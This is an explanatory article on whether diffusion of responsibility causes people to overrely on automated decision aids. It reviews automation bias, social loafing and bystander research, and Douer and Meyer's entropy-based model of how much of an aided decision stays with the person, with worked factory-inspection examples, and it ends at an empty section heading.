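# Diffusion of responsibility to automated systems as a cause of overreliance

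## What the proposal says and the terms it uses

Diffusion of responsibility is the drop in a person's sense of responsibility when others share the task or the decision. Psychologists first studied it in groups of people. Since the 1990s, some of them have suggested that an automated system can have the same effect on the person who works with it. They suggest that this is one reason why people accept wrong advice from such systems or overlook what the systems miss. The proposal covers any decision aid ("aid" for short), meaning an automated system that detects events or recommends decisions while a person keeps the final say. Examples include a cockpit monitor and a language model that proposes a diagnosis to a doctor.

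Suppose a factory inspector checks circuit boards for defects such as cracked capacitors, scratches and bad solder joints. A robot has already scanned each board and circled every defect it found in red, and her job is to find the ones it missed. For hours the marks are right. Then a board arrives with an unmarked cracked capacitor. She looks it over as she did the others and lets it pass. Psychologists at the Technische Universität Berlin gave people almost exactly this job in *Lean back or lean in?* (2023).

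The diffusion proposal accounts for her miss with a chain of three steps:

1. The aid shares the decision. Two parties now inspect each board, where she used to be the only one.
2. Because of that, the person feels less responsible for the result.
3. Because she feels less responsible, she checks less, and so she misses what the aid missed or goes along with it where it is wrong.

Checking means looking at information other than the aid's output to find out whether the output is right.

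Each of these steps can be true while another is false. The inspector may see the robot as a tool, like a lamp, and still feel responsible for every board. She may feel that she shares responsibility with the robot but still check every board fully, out of habit or because the procedure requires it. Or she may feel fully responsible but check less because she is tired or because the robot is nearly always right. The Berlin result looks rather like this last case. People who worked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five defects it had missed, while people who worked alone found 4.2, yet both groups said they had felt responsible for the task. Evidence that people miss more when working with a machine therefore doesn't support the proposal unless it also shows that they feel less responsible and check less as a result.

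### Overreliance and its two kinds of error

Overreliance is the act of accepting an aid's output, or leaving it unchecked, when checking would have been worth the effort. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also treats overreliance as an action and distinguishes it from trust, which is a state of mind.

Whether relying on the robot counts as overreliance depends on whether checking its work is worth the time. Suppose that the robot misses a defect on one board in a hundred and that a careful look takes 20 seconds. Even if the inspector never overlooks a defect, she needs a little over half an hour to catch each one. That is worthwhile for boards that go into hospital ventilators but not for boards that go into musical greeting cards, so an inspector who passed the greeting card boards unchecked would be relying on the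 robot without overrelying on it. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) use a similar standard, which is what a rational decision maker would do to maximise gains and minimise losses. They use the word "misuse" for relying on an aid that one should have ignored, and "disuse" for ignoring an aid that one should have relied on.

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated aid's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who studied airline pilots in the 1990s, defined it as the errors that result when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental short cut, so anyone who adopts this wording literally has partly assumed, before looking at any data, that the cause is a saving of effort. Other writers hardly distinguish automation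 bias from overreliance. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses "automation bias" for any tendency to rely too much on an automated system.

The errors come in two kinds. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not report it, as with the unmarked capacitor. A commission error is following the aid's wrong advice although other available information contradicts it. The inspector would make one if the robot marked a grain of dust as a crack and she scrapped the board, although a proper look would have shown her the dust. Commission errors can be much more serious. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who had this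 checklist, 75 per cent shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25 per cent of those who had a traditional checklist.

Skitka measured both kinds of error in one experiment, described in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges for 100 events that called for a button press. Half of them also had an aid that announced the events and recommended a response. On six events the aid gave no prompt, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges or the map. Students followed it on an average of 3.92 of these, although they knew that the instruments were always accurate and the aid was not. Across all 100 events, students with the aid still did better, with 88.67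 correct responses against 83.68.

Jovchevski and colleagues further divide automation bias into two forms. In the weak form, a person follows the aid without consulting evidence that would contradict it. In the strong form, she is aware of the evidence and follows the aid anyway. The diffusion proposal fits the weak form well because its last step concerns checking. It does not by itself explain the strong form, because an inspector who sees the crack, sees that the robot has not marked it and lets the board go has done her checking. To explain her decision, a defender of the proposal would have to add that people who feel less responsible are also more willing to defer to the aid. That may be true, but it is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

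### Five things that "responsibility" can mean

The proposal is hard to test largely because people use the word "responsibility" for at least five different things. These can vary independently, so the inspector can have a great deal of one and very little of another.

To begin with, her employer has assigned her the duty of finding the defects the robot missed. The robot's arrival may change the wording of this duty, but she has it regardless of how she feels about it. Stating the duty does not guarantee that she will act differently. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, a popular account of research on automation bias, reports that reminding users of an AI hiring tool that the final decision was their responsibility did not help. The reminder may have left their feelings unchanged, or it may have made them feel more responsible without making them check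 more. Only the second possibility would count against the last step of the chain, from feeling responsible to checking.

Causal responsibility is how much a person's own contribution determines the outcome. Suppose a batch has 100 defects and an inspector finds 80% of the defects she looks for. Working alone, she catches 80. If a robot has already caught 95, she catches four of the remaining five. Her duty may be the same, but her causal responsibility is a twentieth of what it was. If she then feels less responsible, the feeling may be accurate rather than a bias.

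Felt responsibility is how responsible a person feels for the task or its outcome, and researchers usually measure it by asking for a rating. The Berlin participants, for example, marked on a seven-point scale how far they agreed with the statement "I felt responsible for the task." The proposal depends on this sense of responsibility. It is also the hardest sense to observe, because a person who gives the rating after the work may report what she thinks a conscientious inspector should have felt.

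Accountability is the expectation that one will have to justify one's decisions to somebody else. The inspector is accountable if her supervisor pulls ten boards every Friday and asks her to explain why she passed them. This is different from felt responsibility, because she can care about the boards without a supervisor checking them, or dread the Friday meeting without caring about the boards. Research does not always use the term this way. Mosier and colleagues found that accountability imposed by the experimenters made no significant difference to pilots' performance, while pilots who reported an internalised sense of "accountability" double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Those pilots seem to have reported something closer to felt responsibility than to an expectation of being questioned.

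Blame is the fault that other people, or the person herself, assign after a bad outcome. Suppose the board with the cracked capacitor fails in a customer's machine months later. The plant manager may blame the inspector, the firm that built the robot, or whoever decided that one human check after the robot was enough. Because blame comes after the event, it cannot explain how carefully the inspector looked at the time, though her expectation of blame might. She can also be blamed in full even if the robot had left her with little influence and little feeling of ownership. So a study showing that onlookers shift blame to a machine has not shown that the person working beside it felt less responsible while she worked.

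### Where the proposal came from, and its rivals

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka set out the idea in a 1996 book chapter, *Human Decision Makers and Automated Decision Aids*. As Dzindolet and colleagues summarise it, the chapter offered three hypotheses about why people use automation inappropriately: they save mental effort, they treat the computer as an authority, or they let responsibility diffuse. Dzindolet and colleagues matched these to three kinds of process (cognitive, social and motivational) that earlier researchers had blamed for productivity losses in human groups. They argued by analogy that if a person and a computer form a group, whatever makes human groups underperform may make this one underperform too.

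The early experiments assumed the idea more than they tested it. Skitka says a working assumption of her group's research was that vigilance drops because operators in many cases turn over responsibility for decisions to the automation. Her comparison of students with and without an aid shows convincingly that vigilance drops, but it cannot show why. She also asked participants, in two questionnaire items, whether the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and for the map task. But a student who agreed might have meant only that the aid had done part of the work, not that she felt less responsible.

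In their standard review of complacency and bias in the use of automation, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) list diffusion of responsibility as one of several causes. Jovchevski and colleagues later sort the empirical explanations into two accounts, one based on saving effort and the other on excessive trust, and do not include diffusion as an account of its own. But *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, an article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, presents a version of the idea, that using an AI system may change how people perceive their own agency and responsibility.

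The rival causes are easy to state:

- **Saving effort.** People tend to spend no more thought on a decision than they must, and the output of an aid that is usually right is a cheap substitute for looking.
- **Trust in the aid's superior judgement.** The person believes that the aid judges better than she does, and so she defers to it.
- **Lapses of attention.** She looks in the right place, but after a long run of correct output, or with other work on her mind, she does not take in what is there.

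Any of these could produce the missed capacitor, as could a drop in felt responsibility, so an investigator cannot identify the cause from the error alone. Several causes may also operate together. The aid in Skitka's study notified students of 94 per cent of events, but they estimated the figure at about 81 per cent on average. They still missed events and followed bad directives. An inflated opinion of the aid's reliability is therefore not necessary for either kind of error, but effort, attention and diffusion all remain possible causes.

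Ibrahim and colleagues recently wrote that overreliance typically emerges "without intent to offload responsibility", which might seem to rule out diffusion. They cite *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), a Microsoft review of about 60 papers. Some behavioural evidence fits their claim. In experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, participants judged whether each of some 200 briefly shown photographs contained a camouflaged soldier, and saw an automated aid's answer only after giving their own. They then chose whether their reward, in cafeteria coupons, should depend on their own decisions or on the aid's. Even among those who had learned that the aid had done far better than they had, 81 per cent chose their own. People who wanted to hand off responsibility would very likely have chosen the aid's, though the stakes were only 50 cents for each correct decision and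 participants had already committed themselves to an answer on every photograph.

The proposal does not require intent. To off-load responsibility on purpose, the inspector would have to think something like "the robot can answer for this one" and act on the thought, but responsibility can also diffuse if the boards simply matter to her a little less than they did when nobody else had looked at them. This can happen without her deciding or noticing, so she could sincerely deny having handed anything over to the robot and still rate her own responsibility lower than she would have alone. The absence of intent therefore counts only against a deliberate version of the second step. Testing the involuntary version requires measuring how responsible people feel with and without an aid.

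## Social loafing theory applied to a machine partner

The proposal treats a person and an automated aid as a small group, so most of its support comes from research on groups of people. Some of that research is about emergencies in which somebody has to act. The rest is about social loafing in ordinary work, which means putting less effort into a task done jointly than into the same task done alone.

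### Bystanders and a staged seizure

The term "diffusion of responsibility" comes from *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968). The researchers put each student in a separate room to discuss personal problems over an intercom with other people, whose voices were all recordings. One voice mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his next turn he began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only the victim's microphone was on, so the student could not tell whether anyone else had responded. The researchers varied how many other people the student believed were listening.

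| Other listeners | Students | Reported the seizure before the voice cut out | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every student who believed that nobody else was listening eventually reported the seizure, but 38 per cent of those who believed that four others were listening never reported it.

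Darley and Latané gave three reasons why a listener might hold back. Everyone present shares the responsibility for helping, so each person feels less of it. They also share any blame for doing nothing. And somebody may already have gone for help, which would make another report redundant. Redundancy is a different explanation from diffusion of responsibility, because a student who thought help was probably on its way could feel fully responsible and still stay in her room. Adding listeners strengthens all three reasons at once, so the reporting rates cannot separate their effects.

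The researchers wrote in their abstract that the presence of others reduced "feelings of personal responsibility", but they reported no ratings of those feelings. When asked afterwards, students in the larger groups said they had been aware of the other listeners but felt that this made no difference to what they did. This could mean that responsibility diffuses without people noticing. It could also mean that felt responsibility never changed, and that the students held back for one of the other reasons.

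A group may do no worse than one person alone, even when each member does less. If five listeners act independently and each has a 31 per cent chance of reporting before the voice cuts out, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84 per cent. This is almost exactly the same as for a single listener, although in the first minute the victim was better off with one or two listeners than with five. Skitka's students likewise did better overall with an aid, despite the events they missed.

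These students knew that something was wrong and hesitated to act. Many of those who never reported the seizure had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. But a circuit-board inspector who does not look closely never learns that a capacitor is cracked, so her case is closer to the experiments on effort.

### Loafing on ordinary tasks

In *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) asked male undergraduates to shout or clap as loudly as they could for five seconds, alone or in groups of two, four or six. They produced 71 per cent as much sound pressure per person in pairs as they did alone, 51 per cent in groups of four and 40 per cent in groups of six.

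Some of this loss is mechanical, because sound waves partly cancel one another and people don't all peak at the same moment. To isolate effort, the researchers ran a second experiment in which participants wore blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of people shouting. On some trials, a participant shouted alone but was led to believe that others were shouting with him. He produced 82 per cent of his solo output when he believed he had one partner and 74 per cent when he believed he had five. Poor coordination cannot explain this drop, since nobody else was shouting. Real groups of two and six in the same experiment managed only 66 and 36 per cent, and the researchers attributed about half of that loss to loafing.

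Inspecting boards takes mental effort, which is harder to measure than noise. Latané and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who evaluated poems and editorials reported less mental effort when they were among other unidentifiable evaluators than when they alone were responsible. *Lean back or lean in?* describes an experiment by Cymek and Manzey (2022) that is even closer to the inspector's job. Two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the second person found that the first made almost no errors, she checked less and less often and missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole check alone.

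In the best-known review of this research, *Social Loafing* (1993), Karau and Williams combined 78 studies. On average, people working collectively put in 0.44 standard deviations less effort than people working alone. If effort follows a bell curve, the average person in a group tries about as hard as someone at the 33rd percentile of people working alone. This effect is moderate and varies a lot. People loaf more when nobody can evaluate their individual contribution, when they see little value in the task, when their co-worker does well, and when their work duplicates someone else's.

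There is some evidence, though less, that people in groups also feel less responsible. Forsyth, Zyzniewski and Giammanco (2002), in *Responsibility Diffusion in Cooperative Collectives*, cite a 1981 study of loafing in which participants reported feeling less responsible when working in a group than when working alone. In their own experiment, groups of two to eight students took a test together, learned that they had done well or badly, and then divided 100 points among the members according to how responsible each had been. The share of responsibility fell in proportion to group size.

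That result is weaker than it looks because the points measure only how people divide responsibility among themselves. Anyone who divides 100 points evenly must give herself 50 in a pair and 12.5 in a group of eight, so her share could fall while her own sense of responsibility stayed constant. The students also knew whether they had succeeded or failed before they answered. Members of pairs assigned more responsibility to their partners after failure than after success, which suggests that some of them were protecting their self-esteem.

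### The collective effort model

Karau and Williams explained the pattern with what they called the collective effort model. In outline, it makes a person's effort depend on three things:

- **Expectancy:** how much trying harder improves her own performance.
- **Instrumentality:** how much her own performance changes the group's result.
- **Value:** how much that result matters to her.

The three factors multiply, so people make little effort if any one is close to zero. An inspector has little reason to try if the cracks are too fine for her to see however hard she looks, if the robot has already found every defect, or if she does not care what happens to the boards.

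Felt responsibility is not one of the model's three terms, so anyone who uses the model to support the diffusion proposal has to decide which term it belongs under. It fits best under value. When the inspector feels less responsible, a failed board matters less to her because it seems less her own doing. But the other two terms can also lower effort, without any diffusion of responsibility. The clearer case is instrumentality, which falls whenever a partner does most of the work well. Cymek and Manzey's second checkers may have eased off for this reason, having seen that there was little left to find.

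### What a machine partner changes

A robot can raise or lower an inspector's expectancy that more effort will improve her performance. If it finds the easy defects and leaves her the ones that careful looking seldom reveals, trying harder gains her little. But robots and people may be good at different things. *Lean back or lean in?* notes that people are often better at telling dust from cracks, for example. Her effort still improves her performance on such tasks.

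Instrumentality falls as the robot improves, for the same reason that the inspector's causal responsibility does. The robot doesn't directly change value, which is how much the result matters to her. A ventilator that fails because of a cracked capacitor harms the patient just as much whether or not a robot scanned the board, and the inspector's wages may be the same too. If the result matters less to her once the robot arrives, something about how she sees her part in it must have changed, and the diffusion proposal depends on that change.

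The conditions that encourage loafing among people also seem to differ when the partner is a machine. In the shouting experiments the meter recorded only the total, so the men could "hide in the crowd", a phrase Latané and colleagues borrowed from an earlier writer. A robot usually leaves a record of its marks, so any unmarked defect the inspector finds is clearly her own discovery. Her contribution may therefore be easier to identify beside a robot than beside a colleague. Whether this matters depends on the factory, because a supervisor who counts only the boards that leave the building will not look at the record.

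The inspector's work is highly redundant by design, because she searches the same boards for the same defects as the robot. Unlike the students on the intercom, she does not have to guess whether her partner has acted, since the red circles show that it has. But an unmarked board may be sound, or the robot may have missed something, and she can find out only by doing the whole search again.

People may put in less effort when they expect a partner to do badly, or when they expect a partner to do well. Latané and colleagues suggested that people might shout less because they suspect the others of shirking, while Karau and Williams's review found more loafing beside a good partner. The second effect is the one that should carry over to machines, because an inspector has no reason to think a robot lazy but, after hours of correct marks, has good reason to think it capable. Even among people,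 a capable partner does not always reduce effort. Darley and Latané told five students that the other listener was a premedical student who sometimes worked in an emergency ward. All five reported the seizure, about as fast as students who had an ordinary partner. Darley and Latané pointed out that fetching the experimenter takes no medical skill, so the partner's expertise gave the students no reason to leave it to him.

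### An illustration in numbers

A made-up example shows the difference between diffusion and sensible effort-saving. Suppose one board in twenty has a fault, and the inspector finds 80 per cent of faults when she checks. A missed fault costs 1,000, and a check costs 1.50 in her time and effort. The value of a check is the probability that a fault is still there, times the probability that she finds it, times the loss she prevents.

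| Situation | Value of a check to her | Does she check at a cost of 1.50? |
|---|---|---|
| She works alone | 0.05 × 0.80 × 1,000 = 40 | Yes |
| An aid catches 95% of faults | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.80 × 1,000 = 2 | Yes |
| The same aid, but she counts only half the loss as her own | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.80 × 500 = 1 | No |
| An aid catches 97% of faults, and she counts the whole loss | 0.05 × 0.03 × 0.80 × 1,000 = 1.20 | No |

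In both of the last two rows, an observer would see an inspector who passes boards without looking. But when she discounts the loss, she is overrelying on the aid. Over 10,000 boards, the 95 per cent aid misses 25 faults. She could have found 20 of them, which would have saved 20,000 for 15,000 worth of checking. With the 97 per cent aid, she could find only 12 faults, so she would spend 15,000 to save 12,000. Skipping the check is then the right decision, and it does not depend on her sense of responsibility.

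Diffusion and effort-saving can work together to stop her checking. With the 95 per cent aid, she stops once she counts less than 75 per cent of the loss as her own. Working alone, she would have to count less than 3.75 per cent of it. A modest drop in felt responsibility would therefore not change her behaviour if checks were clearly worthwhile, but it could stop her checking if a good aid had made them barely worthwhile.

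The inspector can also overrely on the aid without any diffusion of responsibility. If the aid catches 95 per cent of faults but she believes it catches 97, she will skip checks that are worth making because she has misjudged the aid. Or she may aim too low. Latané and colleagues considered whether their participants were trying to make enough noise rather than as much as possible, and thought it unlikely because the experimenters kept reminding them to be as loud as they could. Settling for enough is more plausible for an inspector. Alone, she would let through one faulty board in 100. The 95 per cent aid lets through one in 400 without her, so she could stop checking and still let through only a quarter as many as before.

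To show that diffusion of responsibility causes overreliance, an experimenter would have to vary only how much the person regards the loss as her own, while keeping the fault rate, the aid's actual and believed accuracy, and the costs fixed.

### Whether a machine is enough of a partner

One objection to the analogy with human groups is that a robot does not resent a colleague who leaves the work to it, has no opinion of her, and cannot be punished when the work is faulty. Several explanations of loafing depend on a partner who can feel resentment, judge others or be punished, but the absence of these traits does not always affect effort in the same direction.

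Loafing should be more tempting beside a robot than beside a colleague, because the loafer doesn't risk a robot's anger or contempt. In their 2020 experiment, described in *Lean back or lean in?*, Onnasch and Panayotidis similarly predicted more loafing with a robot than with a human partner, because people would feel less judged. However, people sometimes loaf because they refuse to work hard for a partner who is shirking, and a robot doesn't give them that reason.

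Rewards and punishments are a bigger problem for the analogy. Latané and colleagues reasoned that if a group of *n* people divides its reward equally, each member gets back only 1/*n* of what her own effort adds, so her incentive to work shrinks by the same factor. In a pair that is a half, as in the illustration. But a robot isn't paid, so if the firm pays a bonus for every defect caught, the inspector need not split it with her partner, and her incentive to find one more defect doesn't shrink. Two careless inspectors might also hope to share a reprimand, but the firm cannot reprimand a robot. An inspector who thought this through might conclude that only she could be held to account, and feel more responsible than she would beside a colleague. She might also expect the blame to go to the robot's manufacturer, but then she would be sharing responsibility with other people, not with the robot.

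People in a group do not always share responsibility evenly. Forsyth and colleagues describe an experiment in which boys made designs with dominoes in groups of three. The boys all did much the same work, but the one who placed the first domino felt more responsible for how the group did. Forsyth and colleagues also note that leaders tend to claim more of the credit for a group's work than ordinary members do. An inspector with the final say resembles a leader, which should keep responsibility with her. But the robot goes first, and if going first increases responsibility, some of it may shift to the robot.

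The objection therefore applies to only part of social loafing theory. An inspector can ease off because the robot has already done most of the work, and this only requires the robot to work well. But for responsibility to diffuse, she must in some sense treat the robot as someone who can share it.

Defenders of the analogy reply that people do treat machines this way, whatever they believe about them. They often cite *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996), in which 56 students ranked 12 items, such as a flashlight and a mirror, by how useful they would be for surviving in a desert. Each student then discussed the items with a computer and ranked them again. The computer's ranking was a fixed reshuffling of the student's, so everyone faced the same amount of disagreement. Half the students were told that they and the computer would receive the same evaluation, and the other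 half that they would be evaluated on their own work alone. Separately, half were told that they belonged to the "blue team" with a "blue computer", and the rest that they were individuals working with a "green computer".

The team label had no detectable effect, but expecting the shared evaluation made students feel more like part of a team with the computer, see it as more similar to themselves, rate its information as better and move their final rankings closer to its ranking. Nass and colleagues concluded that being in a team with a computer has the same effects as being in a team with a person. *Teaming with Machines*, a later textbook chapter, similarly holds that people generally apply the scripts of human interaction to technologies, though a technology's design makes a difference.

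The experiment is good evidence that a few words about a shared evaluation can make people feel allied with a computer and follow it more. It is much weaker evidence for diffusion of responsibility. No student worked with a human partner, so the claim that the effects are the same as with a human partner rests on a comparison with earlier studies. The researchers also did not measure effort, checking or felt responsibility. The students who shared an evaluation conformed more, but they also thought better of the computer's information, so they may have followed it because they trusted it, while feeling just as responsible for the ranking as the other students. To separate trust from diffusion, researchers would need to compare identical advice from a person and a computer, and record both how responsible people felt and what they checked.

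## Measuring how much of an aided decision remains the person's

To judge whether someone working with a machine feels less responsible than she should, a researcher needs to know how much of the outcome that person still determines. Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a way to calculate this in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They define a person's causal responsibility as her unique share in determining what she and the automation end up doing, meaning the part that nobody could have predicted from knowing everything about the automation.

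### Entropy and the responsibility formula

The calculation uses entropy, which measures how uncertain something is. If a factory scraps half its boards at random, guessing the fate of the next board is like guessing a coin toss, and the entropy is 1 bit. If it scraps one board in a hundred, anyone who guesses "pass" will nearly always be right, and the entropy is only 0.08 bits. If it never scraps a board, the entropy is zero. To calculate entropy, multiply the probability of each possible result by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, add up the products and reverse the sign:

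H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Z stands for the action that the person and the automation end up taking, and p(z) is the probability of each possible action z. Douer and Meyer's formula for the person's share is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) ÷ H(Z)

- **Y₁ to Yₘ** are the automation's readings of m features of the situation, such as the brightness of different spots on a board.
- **Yₐ** is the automation's analysis, meaning the probability it assigns to each possible state of affairs, such as "sound" or "faulty".
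- **Yₛ** is the action the automation selects.
- **The vertical bar** means "given", so the top line is the uncertainty about Z that remains, on average, for someone who knows all of the automation's readings, analysis and choices.

The person's share ranges from 0, if knowing the automation's part removes all uncertainty about the action, to 1, if it removes none.

When an aid only recommends and the person's choice takes effect, the formula simplifies to H(X | Y) ÷ H(X), where X is the person's choice and Y is the aid's recommendation. Suppose a robot recommends passing half of the boards and scrapping the other half, and the inspector follows either recommendation 90 per cent of the time. She scraps half the boards overall, so H(X) is 1 bit. After a "scrap" recommendation, the remaining uncertainty about her choice is −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits. It is the same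 after a "pass", so H(X | Y) is also about 0.47 bits, and her share is 0.47 ÷ 1, or 0.47.

| How often she follows the robot | Her share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

She departed from the robot's recommendation on only one board in ten, but her share was 0.47 because the observer could not predict which ones. The share is not the percentage of boards she decided.

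The share measures how independent an inspector's choices are of the aid. It does not measure how good those choices are or how much she checks. An inspector who ignored the robot and tossed a coin would have a share of 1, and one who always did the opposite of what it recommended would have a share of 0. An inspector who examines every board and agrees with the robot on 99 per cent of them has a share of 0.08, the same as one who follows the robot without looking at the boards but presses the wrong button once in a hundred times.

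### What raises and lowers the share

Douer and Meyer calculated the share for different designs of a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves a human operator to decide whether to fire. They describe each party's accuracy by its sensitivity, the number of standard deviations between the average reading from a target and the average reading from a non-target. If the operator and the weapon's designers weigh the possible errors alike, her share falls below 20 per cent once the weapon is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and is close to zero once it is more than three times as sensitive. If the two are equally sensitive, her share is 40 to 60 per cent when both are good and 60 to 80 per cent when both are poor, because a poor classifier's recommendations give her little reason to change her mind.

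Her share can also rise when she and the designers disagree about which errors are worse. With a weapon three times as sensitive as she is, her share is under 10 per cent if they agree and 40 to 50 per cent if they disagree widely, because even accurate recommendations are less useful to her when they reflect the designers' priorities instead of her own.

These figures assume an ideal operator who is perfectly rational, knows exactly how accurate the weapon is, and has her own information that is independent of the weapon's readings. The basic formula doesn't require a rational person, but it does require stable conditions. Whoever applies it must also know, or estimate from long observation, how often the person and the automation take each possible action.

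The model also doesn't account for change over time. An inspector might check carefully in her first week with a robot and hardly at all by her tenth, and a single figure for the whole period would not show the change. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the share at intervals to see whether it stabilizes. Even then, the share is an average over many decisions, so it does not show how responsible she was for a particular board.

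### Two experiments with rectangles

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether people behave as the model predicts. They compared theoretical responsibility, which is the share an ideal person would have; measured responsibility, which is the share calculated from participants' actual choices; and subjective responsibility, which is participants' own rating of their contribution.

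Sixty students, most of them in engineering, acted as quality inspectors. On each trial they saw a rectangle that stood for a product and either accepted or rejected it. Defective products, which made up 40 per cent of the total, tended to be taller than intact ones, but the heights overlapped. An aid also classified each product, and a small square on the same screen showed the result, red for defective and green for intact. Students gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact product and lost two for accepting a defective one.

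For half the students, the heights overlapped so much that even an ideal inspector without an aid would have classified only about 69 per cent of products correctly. For the other half, the figure was about 87 per cent. Each student completed 100 trials with an aid that was right 69 per cent of the time and 100 with one that was right 87 per cent.

In a second experiment, 30 other students all worked with the hard rectangles. One of their two aids was the earlier 87 per cent aid. The other was just as sensitive but much more cautious, flagging 99.6 per cent of defective products but also 65 per cent of intact ones.

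| Rectangles | Aid | Theoretical share | Measured share | Subjective rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Right 69% of the time | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Right 87% of the time | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Right 69% of the time | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Right 87% of the time | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Right 87% of the time | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Cautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

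Across the six rows, theoretical and measured shares correlated at 0.98, and measured shares and subjective ratings at 0.94. Both figures come from only six averages, so they are weak evidence of how well the model predicts any one person's behaviour. A correlation can also be very high even when individual predictions are far off.

The students departed most clearly from the model when they had the hard rectangles and the 87 per cent aid. They should have left almost everything to the aid, but their measured share was more than three times the model's prescribed value. In both experiments, the students and the aid together had a sensitivity of 2.0, while the aid alone had 2.3, so the students would have done better to copy it every time. Douer and Meyer conclude that the students overestimated their own ability. The instructions may have contributed too, because they asked students to rate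 and compare the two aids, which gave them a reason to keep testing the aid against their own judgement. Looking at the rectangle also took almost no effort. These students relied on the aid too little, so the experiments did not produce the overreliance that the diffusion proposal is meant to explain.

Despite their name, the subjective ratings also don't directly measure felt responsibility. Students rated whether they had used the aid's indications, whether they had relied on them more than on their own abilities, and whether they could have done as well without the aid. None of these statements mentions responsibility. The correlation of 0.94 therefore shows that students knew roughly how much they had relied on the aid, but it doesn't show that they felt less responsible.

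Another item came closer to measuring the person's share of the decision. Participants rated their agreement that "a human remains responsible for the classification process" when using the aid. In the first experiment, average agreement was 5.9 out of 7 for the weaker aid. For the better aid, it was 5.0 among students with easy rectangles and 4.3 among those with hard ones. The item is about users in general, but the ratings suggest that people think a user is less responsible when the aid is better.

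Students' ratings of their own contribution also depended more on how good they thought the aid was than on their measured share. They may have assumed that a good aid left them little to add. If so, an overrated aid could make people underestimate their part in a decision. But students rated the aid and their own contribution on the same questionnaire, so one answer may have influenced the other.

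### An observer's view, and a dairy control room

Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, ran the task again with 30 pairs of students. One member of each pair, the actor, classified hard rectangles with the 69 and 87 per cent aids. The other, the observer, sat behind the actor and watched the screen. Actors took a larger share of the decisions with the weaker aid, as the model predicted, and actors and observers generally rated the actor's share similarly. But actors tended to blame bad outcomes on the aid more than on their own limitations, and observers took too little account of the aid's abilities when they judged the actor.

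Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the formula to a real job at a cheese factory in Israel. A sensor in each of 30 milk containers alerts the control room when the container is empty, and an operator then presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and wrongly reports that a container holding milk is empty. If the operator flushes that container, the detergent ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. The operator can first walk over, climb a ladder and look inside, but if the container is empty, the 15-minute delay costs 750 shekels.

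Operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a container was full about 90 per cent of the time. The sensors are much more reliable, since only about one alert in 3,900 is false. Even if the operator thinks the container is full after an alert, there is a 99.8 per cent chance that it is empty. The expected loss from flushing it is about 11 shekels, compared with about 748 from going to look. The best policy is therefore to flush after every alert. Under that policy the alert completely determines what the operator does, so the operator's causal responsibility is zero.

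The factory's staff saw it differently. The researchers described three incidents to a control-room operator, a shift supervisor, a production worker, the quality assurance manager and the chief financial officer. In one, an operator obeyed a false alert and flushed a container that the shift supervisor had filled half an hour earlier, which cost 10,000 shekels. The control-room operator thought the operator in the story bore little responsibility, but the other four held him fully or almost fully responsible. In another, an operator who doubted an alert went to look and found the container empty. Most of the staff thought he had acted correctly, although by the model's calculation he should have stayed at his desk.

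These ratings are anecdotal, as Douer and colleagues acknowledge, because they come from only one person in each job. They add that their laboratory work also found that people hold others more responsible than themselves. According to the paper on the two rectangle experiments, however, students rated another person's responsibility much as they rated their own once the two ratings were on a common scale.

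The gap between the calculated zero and the staff's ratings also doesn't prove that the staff were biased. The calculation considers only flushing the container or climbing the ladder, but the supervisor pointed out that the operator could have called the colleague who had filled it. Calling about every alert would not pay, because only one of about 3,900 alerts a month is false and each call would have to cost less than about 1.30 shekels. But it might be worth calling when a colleague has just been filling containers. The model's zero is an average over all alerts, while the staff were judging a single alert that a nearby colleague had the information to settle.

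### When feeling less responsible is accurate

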